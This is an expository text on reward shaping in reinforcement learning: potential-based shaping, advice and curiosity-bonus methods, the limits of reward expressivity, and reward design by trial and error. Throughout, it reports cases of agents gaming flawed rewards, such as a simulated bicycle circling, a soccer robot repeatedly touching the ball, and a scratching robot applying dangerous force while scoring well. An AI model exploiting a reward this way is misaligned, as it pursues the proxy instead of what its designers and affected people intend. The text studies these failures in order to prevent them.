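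Suppose the designer uses the ideal potential but every estimate starts at −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a wrong step that earns −0.01 has a target of −0.01 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.91. This is higher than −1, so the estimate rises and the agent repeats the wrong step. If the estimates start at 1 instead, a right step has a target of 0.9, so its estimate falls and the agent tries all the other actions first. Müller and Kudenko saw both failures in a 25-by-25 grid, where agents with the ideal potential and starting estimates of −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at zero learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, because untried actions tied with the right ones.

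Choosing better starting estimates would solve this, but it is difficult with a neural network. Müller and Kudenko instead add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except end states, which adds b to the reward for every step that does not end the run. They set

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r is the task reward for an ordinary step. In a grid task with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they used a potential based on the distance to the goal and tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. For each of these, only the agents with the matching offset learned the optimal route within 250,000 steps.

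They found the same pattern with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In CartPole, where each step gives a reward of 1, agents with an offset b of zero or less learned faster than agents without shaping, and agents with a positive offset scored close to zero. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley and each step gives a reward of -1, the potential was the car's speed. Only agents with offsets of 0 and 1 learned to solve the task reliably, and those with an offset of 1, which cancels the -1 per step, did best.

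The size of the differences between potentials also matters. If a designer gives the first place in the corridor a potential of 1, the second 2, and so on, moving forward from the first place earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The reward shrinks to 0 at the ninth place and is negative from the tenth onwards, because discounting removes a tenth of the next place's potential, which keeps growing. The optimal policy is still to move forward, but the agent gets a small penalty for each correct step from the tenth place on. To avoid this, Müller and Kudenko propose a potential that grows exponentially. If it doubles at each place, moving forward always earns 0.8 times the current potential.

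### Potentials from a vision-language model

Writing a potential by hand takes expertise, so researchers have looked for ways to automate it. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave a vision-language model a short description of the goal and pairs of images from training, and asked which image in each pair showed more progress. They then trained a second model to score single images, using these labels to give higher scores to images that showed more progress. They mapped the scores to a range from 0 to 0.9 and used them as potentials. The upper limit keeps the potential below the task reward of 1, so that reaching the goal still earns a positive shaped reward.

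The tests of the method covered seven tasks for simulated robot arms, such as pressing a button and opening a microwave, with five training runs per task. The vision-language models were small, with 8 and 16 billion parameters. They ordered two images correctly 75% of the time for the microwave, 59% for the button and about 48% for opening a drawer or a door, where always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. The model used for the button, drawer and door tasks also chose whichever image came second in at least 80% of its answers.

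Agents with the learned potential nevertheless did better than agents with only the task reward, though only slightly for the drawer and the door, where the labels were no better than chance. In the button task, they learned faster than agents with a hand-written dense reward. When Müller and Kudenko added the learned scores directly to the task reward instead of using them as potentials, the agents learned worse policies in three of the five tasks where the labels were better than chance. This fits the invariance theorem, which does not cover directly added scores. However, five runs per task is a small sample, and learning in the more cluttered kitchen tasks was slower and less reliable.

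### The best policy and the policy the agent has learned

Policy invariance guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies, but a designer deploys the policy the agent has when training stops. If the robot with the bad potential trained for only twenty runs, it would most likely still stop at A and earn 5 instead of 9. Two potentials with the same optimal policies can therefore lead to different behaviour in use, and the theorem gives no limit on how long the difference lasts.

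Even a well-chosen potential can leave an agent stuck. In another version of their grid task, Müller and Kudenko gave the agent a reward of −1 for each step, which called for lowering the potential by about 20 everywhere except where a run ends. The potential must be zero there, so ending a run gave the agent an extra reward of about 20, even if it had run out of time. Some agents learned the route very quickly, but others kept returning to a square where an earlier run had timed out and did not learn the route within the 250,000 steps. With unlimited training, random moves would eventually lead them to the goal often enough to correct this.

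In a more extreme test from their work with vision-language models, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model's labels for the door task with correct ones and then reversed some of them, using 20 training runs for each error rate. When more than half the labels were wrong, the potential pushed the agents away from the door, and early in training they tended to do worse than agents without shaping. But even with every label reversed, the agents learned the task and were outperforming the unshaped agents by the end of training. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading potential may still have made the agents explore more widely.

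## When added reward changes what the agent learns to do

An agent with a misleading potential function can recover if it trains long enough, but other kinds of added reward can change which policy is best. In that case, more training only makes the agent better at the wrong task.

### Loops that pay

The robot's earlier bonus of 2 for moving from A to B was just small enough to be harmless. If the designer sets the bonus to b, going to the goal has a shaped return of b + 9, and shuttling between A and B forever has a shaped return of b/0.19. Looping therefore has the higher return once b exceeds about 2.11. At b = 3, looping returns 15.8 and finishing returns 12.

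The threshold comes from the robot's choice at B. Turning back for another lap delays the reward of 10 by two steps, which lowers its value by 1.9, and earns another bonus one step later, which is worth 0.9b. If 0.9b is more than 1.9, the robot gains by turning back. It then arrives at B again and faces the same choice, so it turns back every time and never reaches the goal. A *positive reward cycle* is a sequence of moves that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain in reward.

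The more weight the agent gives to later rewards, the smaller the bonus that can trap it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two-step delay lowers the value of the final reward by only 0.199, so any bonus above about 0.20 is enough. Klassen gives an example without discounting, in which each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. Delay does not shrink the final reward, so another round trip always increases the total, however large the final reward is. Klassen's remedy is to subtract 3 for each step back, which turns the bonus into a difference of potentials.

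### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into such a loop with their simulated bicycle, which had to reach a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. According to the passage Klassen quotes from their paper, the rider drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On part of each circle it approached the goal and earned reward, and on the rest it moved away without penalty. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, and Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function had reinforced the circling.

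Ng and colleagues report a similar case from robot soccer. The designers rewarded the robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly. Their 1999 paper traces well-known "bugs" of this kind to shaping terms that are not potential-based.

Both reports are short accounts of single projects, so they can't establish how common such loops are. But they do show that a sensible-looking added reward can create one. Each project rewarded something that a good rider or player does.

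### Trainers whose praise creates loops

Unlike a designer, a person who trains an agent by reacting to its actions has no reward formula to check for loops. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such trainers create loops.

Their experiments distinguish two ways a learner could use praise. A reward-maximising learner tries to collect as much praise as it can, while an *action-signalling* learner treats praise as evidence about what the teacher wants. The latter considers many possible target behaviours and uses Bayes' rule to favour those that best explain the teacher's feedback so far.

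Suppose a trainer gives the robot 1 for each "go" and −0.5 for turning back, with no other reward. An action-signalling robot infers that "go" is right at both A and B. A reward-maximising robot gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for finishing and (1 − 0.45) / 0.19, or about 2.9, for shuttling forever, so it shuttles. To stop this, the trainer would have to raise the penalty for turning back above 0.71.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the far corner, without entering the garden that filled the other four tiles. Each participant saw 24 moves, each by a different dog, covering every possible move on the grid. Participants responded to each move on a scale that ran from an uncomfortable shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

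Ho and colleagues looked at a six-step loop in which the dog follows the path most of the way, cuts down through the garden and returns to the start. Four moves are correct, including the one that leaves the garden, and two are wrong. The loop earned an average of +1.20. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), their first report of the experiment, adds that 36 of the 39 participants gave the loop a positive total. Only one gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

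When Ho and colleagues asked, 35 of the 39 participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, which suggests that most did not assume dogs ignore later rewards. To check whether mixing physical and verbal rewards on the scale had affected the results, Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half had only physical responses, such as a tap or a biscuit, and half had only verbal ones. At least one loop was created by 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

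In the original experiment, one group of 15 trainers rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the signalling account predicts. Another group of 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A reward-maximising dog could keep collecting reward from them by walking back and forth along the path. Ho and colleagues had not predicted this second pattern of teaching, and suggest that these trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first.

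Trainers adjust over time, but slowly. In a second set of experiments, 37 people trained a single dog, which improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did. When the dog walked the six-step loop on the eighth day, it earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 trainers gave it a positive total. In a version where the dog first performed perfectly for seven days, the average fell to +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. These trainers still rewarded the correct steps along the way. Ho and colleagues see this as further support for the signalling account, because a trainer who wanted to remove the loop could have quickly done so by cutting praise for those steps. They report the same bias in a third set of experiments, where people trained real learning algorithms.

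People also seem to expect punishment to work as communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to be as effective as a harmful one if it conveys the message.

The gradual decline in praise also fits the account in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), where MacGlashan and colleagues argue that trainers judge an action against the learner's current behaviour. A trainer may praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it once the learner can do better, which no fixed reward function for the task could do.

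Bahrpeyma therefore regards such feedback as closer to an *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the agent currently does in that state. If the robot stops at A half the time and always goes on from B, its value at A is 7, halfway between 5 and 9, so "go" has an advantage of 2. Once the robot always goes on, its value at A is 9 and the advantage of "go" is 0. A trainer who followed this rule would stop praising an action once the robot had learned it. The trainers in the dog experiments reduced their praise but were still giving some after a week of perfect performance.

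On either account, a designer who adds human feedback to the task reward as an ordinary shaping term misinterprets the feedback. The trainer meant "that was right" or "that was better", but the agent receives a reward that it can earn again by repeating the action.

### Converting advice into a potential

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines advice as any teaching signal that a person can give without performing the task, including feedback, instructions, corrections and general rules. Such advice can be hard to express as a potential function. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), an ideal method would accept any reward function as advice, leave the optimal policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good.

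Harutyunyan and colleagues had proposed such a method in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). It gives a potential Φ(s, a) to every pair of state and action, and learns these potentials during training as if they were action values, using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. Once the potentials settle, they satisfy on average

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

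Rearranging this equation shows that the shaping term γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice, so the agent receives the adviser's reward in potential-based form.

A potential Φ(s, a) that depends on the action shifts the value of each action by a different amount, so it can change which action looks best. To recover the right ranking, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent needed to add back only the initial potentials, and could skip the correction if those were zero.

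Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this was a mistake. The agent has to add back the current potentials, which are no longer zero once learning has begun. If it leaves them out, it maximises the task reward plus the raw advice after the potentials settle. With advice worth 3 for arriving at B, the robot would go back to shuttling.

The original tests did not reveal the problem because they used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues built a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal, and had the adviser give a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. Over 50 repetitions, agents without advice learned the shortest route, but agents using the 2015 method did not, even with more random exploration.

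Adding back the current potentials fixed this, but the corrected method learned more slowly with good advice than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the reversed sign. Steady positive advice makes the potentials for the recommended actions increasingly negative. The potential the agent adds back is then more negative than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, so the correction pushes the agent away from those actions.

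### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its ordinary action values from the task reward and separately learns the long-term value of following the advice. When it chooses an action, it adds the two, with a weight on the advice that starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each run until it reaches zero.

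From then on the agent differs from an ordinary learner only in its starting point, so it will find the optimal policy whenever an ordinary learner would, however bad the advice was. In the four-square grid, PIES agents learned the shortest route even when the adviser rewarded them for avoiding the goal. With good advice, they learned faster than unadvised agents in a grid of 400 squares and in a pole-balancing task.

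The method has one setting, the number of runs over which the advice fades, and Behboudian and colleagues chose it according to whether the advice was good or bad. In the small grid, the best results came from fading bad advice over 5 runs and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance. The wrong setting could waste much of the training time or drop good advice too soon, though it would not change the optimal policy.

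### Curiosity bonuses

Designers also add reward that doesn't encode knowledge of how to do the task. A *curiosity bonus*, or intrinsic motivation, rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which helps when the task reward is extremely sparse. It can also distract the agent. In the "noisy TV problem", an agent stays near a source of random events because they never become familiar. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where agents seek out danger, a behaviour known as "dancing with skulls".

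Most curiosity bonuses depend on the agent's whole training history, so a fixed potential over states cannot reproduce them. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues proposed *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), which gives the agent bonuses during a run and subtracts them all on the last step. The optimal policies stay the same as long as every run ends and no bonus depends on actions the agent has not yet taken.

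The repayment has to make up for discounting, so it can become very large in long runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step run requires a repayment of about 23,000 on the last. PBIM sped up learning in small grid tasks, but in Montezuma's Revenge, where runs can be very long, Forbes and colleagues found that agents trained with it never earned any reward from the game. They ran each of PBIM's two versions only once.

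*Generalized reward matching* (GRM), also from 2024, allows bonuses to be subtracted earlier. Each bonus must be subtracted exactly once, and never before the agent has received it. Forbes and colleagues tested a version that subtracts each bonus after a fixed number of steps or at the end of the run, whichever comes first. Short delays worked best, and they settled on one step. For the robot with a bonus of 3 at B, this means subtracting 3/0.9, or 3.33, on its next move, wherever it goes. A potential of 3.33 at B and zero elsewhere would have the same effect.

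Repayment makes the total bonus independent of what the agent does. Forbes and colleagues point out that this is stricter than necessary, because a bonus can depend on the agent's actions without changing which are best. Their 2025 method, *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), estimates the values of the task reward and the bonus separately. It lowers the bonus only where the bonus would make a worse action look at least as good as a better one, and raises it only where the bonus would make a good action look worse.

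The table applies both methods to the robot. For ADOPS it uses the ideal version, which requires the true optimal values.

| | Bonus of 3, unchanged | GRM, one-step delay | ADOPS, ideal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added reward for A to B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Added reward for B to goal | 0 | −3.33 | 0 |
| Added reward for B back to A | 0 | −3.33 | just below −0.8 |
| Return from finishing | 12 | 9 | 12 |
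| Return from looping forever | 15.8 | 0 | just below 12 |

Unlike any potential-based term, ADOPS can let the robot keep its bonus for the first correct step and penalise only the turn back, just enough to make looping worse than finishing.

In practice the optimal values are unknown, so Forbes and colleagues also give a version that uses estimates of how good the agent's current policy is. This version no longer requires that runs end or that bonuses be independent of later actions, but its proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. They argue that the result also holds for approximate estimates if the errors stay bounded. Because the estimates are poor early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tested a variant that phases in the corrections.

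In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues compared these methods with an unmodified curiosity bonus, running each version 10 times. GRM did significantly worse than the unmodified bonus. PIES did well at first, but its scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. This version of PIES faded the bonus itself, while the original fades a separately learned value, but the result still points to a weakness of any method that fades out the added reward. Agents in this game depend on curiosity to find any reward, so they still need the bonus after the guarantee requires it to be gone.

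All three versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES over 20 runs each. The phased-in version scored highest, and significantly higher than the unmodified bonus (p = 0.038). That lead is tentative, because it comes from a single game and Forbes and colleagues tried several variants. GRM and PIES both preserve the optimal policy in theory, but in practice agents using them scored lower than agents whose bonus had no such guarantee.

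## What the guarantee assumes about the task reward

The methods in the last section are all meant to preserve the optimal policies of the task reward R. This is useful only if R rewards the right thing. Policy invariance is a relation between two reward functions, R and R + F, and it holds whether or not R is correct.

Suppose that reaching the goal in the robot's task does harm that the designer would count as −6, but R omits it. The goal's true value is then 10 − 6 = 4, so going to the goal from A is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, less than the 5 for stopping. Under R, going to the goal is still worth 9. With potentials of 2 at A and 6 at B, the shaped values are 7 for going to the goal and 3 for stopping, so the robot learns to go to the goal. If the designer had set the goal's reward to 4 instead of 10, the same potentials would give 1.6 for going to the goal and 3 for stopping, and the robot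 would learn to stop.

Shaping does change how soon the harm begins. Without shaping, a robot that tries "stop" first and never explores keeps stopping at A, so it never does the harm. If the designer uses the optimal values under R as potentials, the same robot reaches the goal by its second run. The designer won't notice the mistake during evaluation, because evaluation also uses R, and under R the robot earns the full 9.

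### Three situations

Sometimes R is the full objective. For example, if the designer of a chess program cares only about winning, a reward for winning covers everything the designer wants. Preserving the optimum then means preserving the best way to do the job, which is how people usually read the theorem.

Often R is only a proxy. Preserving the optimum then means preserving the policy that scores best on the proxy, even if the designer would reject that policy on seeing it. A proxy can also look more accurate than it is. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward learned from data can have a low average error on that data and still produce a policy that falls far short of the best one, mainly because training takes the agent into situations that were rare in the data. For example, a learned reward that was wrong only at the goal would look accurate on records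 of a robot that nearly always stopped at A.

There may also be no R apart from the designer's hints. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote reward functions for simplified driving tasks. The researchers had no true reward to compare these with, so they counted how often seven criteria were violated, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that driving rewards are often weighted sums that researchers adjust until the car drives well.

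In such a case, "preserving the optimum" is undefined until someone decides which terms count as R. If R is only one of the weighted terms, the others are shaping terms, and the theorem covers them only if they are potential-based. If R is the whole sum, there is no shaping term, so there is no separate shaped reward to compare with R.

### When a reward can express a goal

R can capture a designer's full objective only if that objective can be expressed as a reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are records of what happened, and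 between gambles over histories. Those preferences must satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good | The designer can rank stopping at A against reaching the goal and doing harm |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | The designer's preferences do not go round in a circle |
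| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better | If the goal is better than stopping, a 10% chance of the goal is better than a 10% chance of stopping, other things equal |
| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some mix of X and Z is exactly as good as Y | Stopping, worth 5, equals a 5/9 chance of a run worth 9 and otherwise nothing |
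| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor for that step, from 0 to 1 | A run worth 10 beats one worth 5 by 5, or by 4.5 if both start a step later |

The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard account of rational preference in utility theory. They guarantee that a single number for each whole history can represent the preferences. The fifth allows that number to be split into rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward function r and discount γ represent them through

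u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is a step, h is everything that follows it, and u is the value of a history. The discount can differ from step to step, so a designer who uses one fixed γ, as in the robot's task, can express fewer goals.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, one is preferred or the two are equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* therefore concludes that a reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

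The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but the designer still has to find it. The harm omitted from the robot's reward breaks none of the axioms, since a reward of 4 at the goal would have expressed it. The robot does not need to detect the harm, because Bowling and colleagues extend their result to a designer who observes more than the agent does and supplies the reward from outside.

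### Goals that no reward expresses

Some ordinary instructions break the axioms. For example, a designer may want as much reward as possible while keeping the chance of harm at 10% or less. Going to the harmful goal with certainty exceeds the limit, so the designer prefers stopping. If each option is mixed with a 90% chance of stopping, the choice is between a 10% chance of reaching the goal and always stopping. The designer now prefers the chance of reaching the goal, because it is within the limit and has a higher expected reward. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent must maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a threshold.

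In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through rewards that depend only on the current step. The designer can define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three types includes tasks that no such reward can express.

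Suppose Bob passes through two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and has to press a different colour in each. A reward for this task must make both red then blue and blue then red optimal. But then both colours are optimal in both rooms, so pressing the same colour twice is optimal too. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth axiom, because the value of pressing blue in the second room depends on what Bob pressed in the first. Including a record of the first press in Bob's state solves the problem.

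Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in nearly every environment some sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The task reward that potential-based shaping preserves may therefore suit only one environment, even though the shaping itself is safe in all of them.

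Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter test. Some reward makes any given deterministic policy optimal, but training often fails to find the optimum. They therefore require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones an agent might end up with. Three kinds of task usually fail this test:

- **Several objectives.** A single reward can combine objectives only as a weighted sum. It can't express "make the worse of the two scores as high as possible", except in special cases.
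- **Caution about risk.** A designer may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. In utility theory, one would apply a curve to the total that makes each extra unit count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no step-by-step reward can reproduce such a curve for every possible run when γ is at least 0.5. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and a reward for the current step does not take that into account.
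- **Keeping options open.** An example is "always be able to return to the start". The robot satisfies this at B as long as it can turn back. In a building where the door locks behind it, entering B would break the rule. A designer can write a suitable reward for either building, but not one for both.

Potential-based shaping can't repair any of these failures. From a given start state, it shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so if no task reward ranks the policies correctly, no shaped reward does either. Skalse and Abate point instead to algorithms built for such tasks, and some of these algorithms already exist.

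### What behaviour reveals about the reward

A designer who can't write R may try to infer it from the behavior of someone who already does the task well, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. But R and R + F have the same optimal policies when F is potential-based, so the designer can't tell from even a perfect demonstration which of them the demonstrator was following. A reward is *partially identifiable* if several candidates fit the data equally well, however much data there is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which candidates remain possible for each of several kinds of data.

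Reward functions that differ by more than shaping can still produce the same optimal behaviour. If the robot walks from A through B to the goal, an observer learns only that the reward at the goal is above about 5.56, the value above which continuing is better than stopping. The robot would take the same route whether the designer counted the harm as 4, leaving 6 at the goal, or never thought of it.

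An observer can learn more about the reward from a demonstrator who makes mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator follows the soft-max rule, under which small errors are more common than large ones. An observer who knows how noisy the demonstrator is can work out the gaps between action values from how often each mistake occurs. Going on is better than stopping by 4 if the goal reward is 10, but by only 0.4 if it is 6, so the observer can now tell these two rewards apart. Potential-based shaping leaves every such gap unchanged, so the observer still can't tell the shaped reward from the unshaped one.

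People can also compare runs instead of demonstrating the task. If all the runs start in the same place, shaping shifts all their returns equally, so the comparisons can't reveal the shaping. Comparisons between fragments of runs can reveal it, because a fragment may be as short as one step. Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones, since the error rate shows how much better one run is than the other. This result requires unlimited data and people whose errors follow the assumed pattern exactly.

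The ambiguity is harmless if the agent stays in the environment where the demonstrator acted, because all the candidates that fit the demonstrator's policy have the same optimal policies there. The differences between candidates can matter in a new environment. Suppose "go" at A leads to B or to a third location, C, with equal probability. Behaviour can reveal at most the average reward for going, so a reward of 0 for reaching either location looks the same as 10 for reaching B and −10 for reaching C. In a building where "go" always leads to C, the first candidate gives 0 and the second gives −10.

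Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the original's, the learned reward could take any value and still fit the original data. The result depends on rewards that vary with the state the agent enters. Potential-based shaping does not cause this problem, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in the new environment too.

### Tuning rewards by trial and error

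Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 experts design rewards for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the last step, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The experts knew this score, so the objective was clear. They chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each combination of hungry and thirsty, and tried to train the best agent they could.

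For 53% of the experts, the resulting reward function did not encode the task, because its optimal policy differed significantly from the behaviour they wanted. Booth and colleagues found that experts typically judged how good each situation was relative to the others, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose the food is three steps from the water, and a designer gives −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for not being hungry. The order is sensible, but with little discounting, the best policy under this reward is never to eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.7 per step. An agent that makes trips to the food earns at most about 0.6 per step, because it eats for only about ten steps before it gets thirsty and has to walk back at −1 per step.

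A potential that is higher when the agent is not thirsty could have given the same hint without giving the agent an incentive to stay at the water.

Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their rewards to their chosen algorithm or settings, so the rewards worked well there but not more generally. When the researchers changed the discount factor, learning rate or algorithm in simulations with thousands of reward functions, the new ranking of the rewards was largely unrelated to the old one. A designer who tunes a reward until the agent behaves well has tested it only on the policies that one algorithm found. A different algorithm might find the reward's optimal policy, which could be to stay at the water.

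A study of 30 people using one grid can't establish how common such errors are in the field. But the task was simple, and the experts knew the true score, which many designers don't know. In a later study with the same kind of grid, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners had to choose rewards to suit another person's preferences.

Language models can now do the tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one method in which a model writes eight reward functions, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the function that produced the best agent. Many of these methods pick the best agent by a benchmark's score, which then takes the place of R.

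The benchmark rewards also have faults. On tasks for simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the study's raters, only two people, both of whom wrote the paper, judged all nine unnatural. Hand-programmed robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In another task, a simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a measured force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Adding a potential-based term to any of these rewards would not change how well such behaviour scores relative to the alternatives.

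### Objective or training signal

Researchers disagree about what a reward function is for. Abel and colleagues distinguish two roles that earlier writers had identified. Reward can define the task, and it can give the agent hints along the way that help it learn the task.

If the reward defines the objective, shaping is needed only when learning is too slow without it. The designer has to show that F leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The designer also has to get R right, because the agent has no other information about the goal. Sutton and Barto take this position in their standard textbook, where they advise designers to use reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Booth and colleagues point out that, in the same book, they add an exploration bonus to one agent's reward.

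Others see reward only as a training signal for producing an agent that behaves well. Some alignment researchers also argue that a trained agent need not be pursuing reward at all, because reward only strengthens whatever tendencies led to it. Policy invariance then matters less. A bad optimal policy does no harm if no agent learns it, and preserving a good one does not help a robot that stops at A throughout training. On this view, the designer should judge R + F as a whole by the behaviour it produces. The designer still needs a standard of good behaviour, such as the seven driving criteria, and one who forgot the harm at the goal when writing R could also forget it when setting that standard.

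*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the true objective. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people wrote a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combined these into a probability distribution over the true reward. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach because the experts' rewards were better as evidence about the task than as definitions of it.

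A robot using this approach could assign a probability p to R omitting a harm of 6 at the goal. Going on is then worth 9 − 5.4p, so the robot should stop at A if p exceeds about 74%. A more cautious robot that judged each action by its worst plausible value would stop even if p were much lower, because going on would be worth 3.6 in the worst case and stopping is worth 5.

Shaping complicates this inference. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each arrival at B and the robot treats the total reward as evidence of what the designer wants, it may conclude that the designer values visits to B for their own sake. To avoid this, the designer can tell the robot which terms are hints, or use only potential-based shaping terms, which do not change how the reward ranks policies.

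## How weights set exchange rates between values

A task reward often has to cover several objectives, such as safety, speed and comfort, but the agent receives only one number per step. Turning several objectives into one number is called *scalarisation*. The usual method, linear scalarisation, multiplies the reward for each objective by a weight and adds the results:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each pair of weights sets an exchange rate. Suppose a delivery robot gets −1 for each minute of delay and −20 for each scratch it leaves on the furniture. Its best policy is to scratch the furniture whenever this saves more than 20 minutes. The designer has treated one scratch as equal to 20 minutes of delay, perhaps without thinking of it that way. Doubling both weights wouldn't change this rate, because only their ratio matters.

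The exchange rate also depends on the units. If the designer starts measuring delay in seconds and keeps the same weights, a scratch counts the same as only 20 seconds of delay. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) warns that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small. A weight of 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on speed therefore does not show that safety has priority.

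In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2026) describes planning software for self-driving cars, which typically scores each candidate trajectory by a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, then picks the trajectory with the best score. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights express a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk. Wang's other example is a simulated rule for sharing donor livers, which ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. The penalty determines how much more urgent a distant patient's case must be to rank above a nearer patient's.

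### The crash rate a reward accepts

Exchange rates are harder to see when they involve risk. Suppose the task reward for a self-driving car is 100 for a completed trip, 0 for a trip it never begins and −1000 for a trip that ends in a crash, with no discounting. If the probability of a crash is p, setting off has an expected return of

100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p

The expected return from setting off equals 0, the return for staying parked, when the probability of a crash is 1/11. This probability is the *indifference point*, where the gamble and the sure outcome have the same expected return. Under this reward, the best policy is to set off whenever the probability of a crash is below 1/11.

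Even with a crash penalty ten times the reward for a completed trip, ten completed trips make up for one crash. If each trip earns 100, the designer would have to set the penalty at about −100 million to lower the accepted rate to one crash in a million trips. Calculating the indifference point shows how much risk the rewards allow, which people can judge without knowing how the agent learns.

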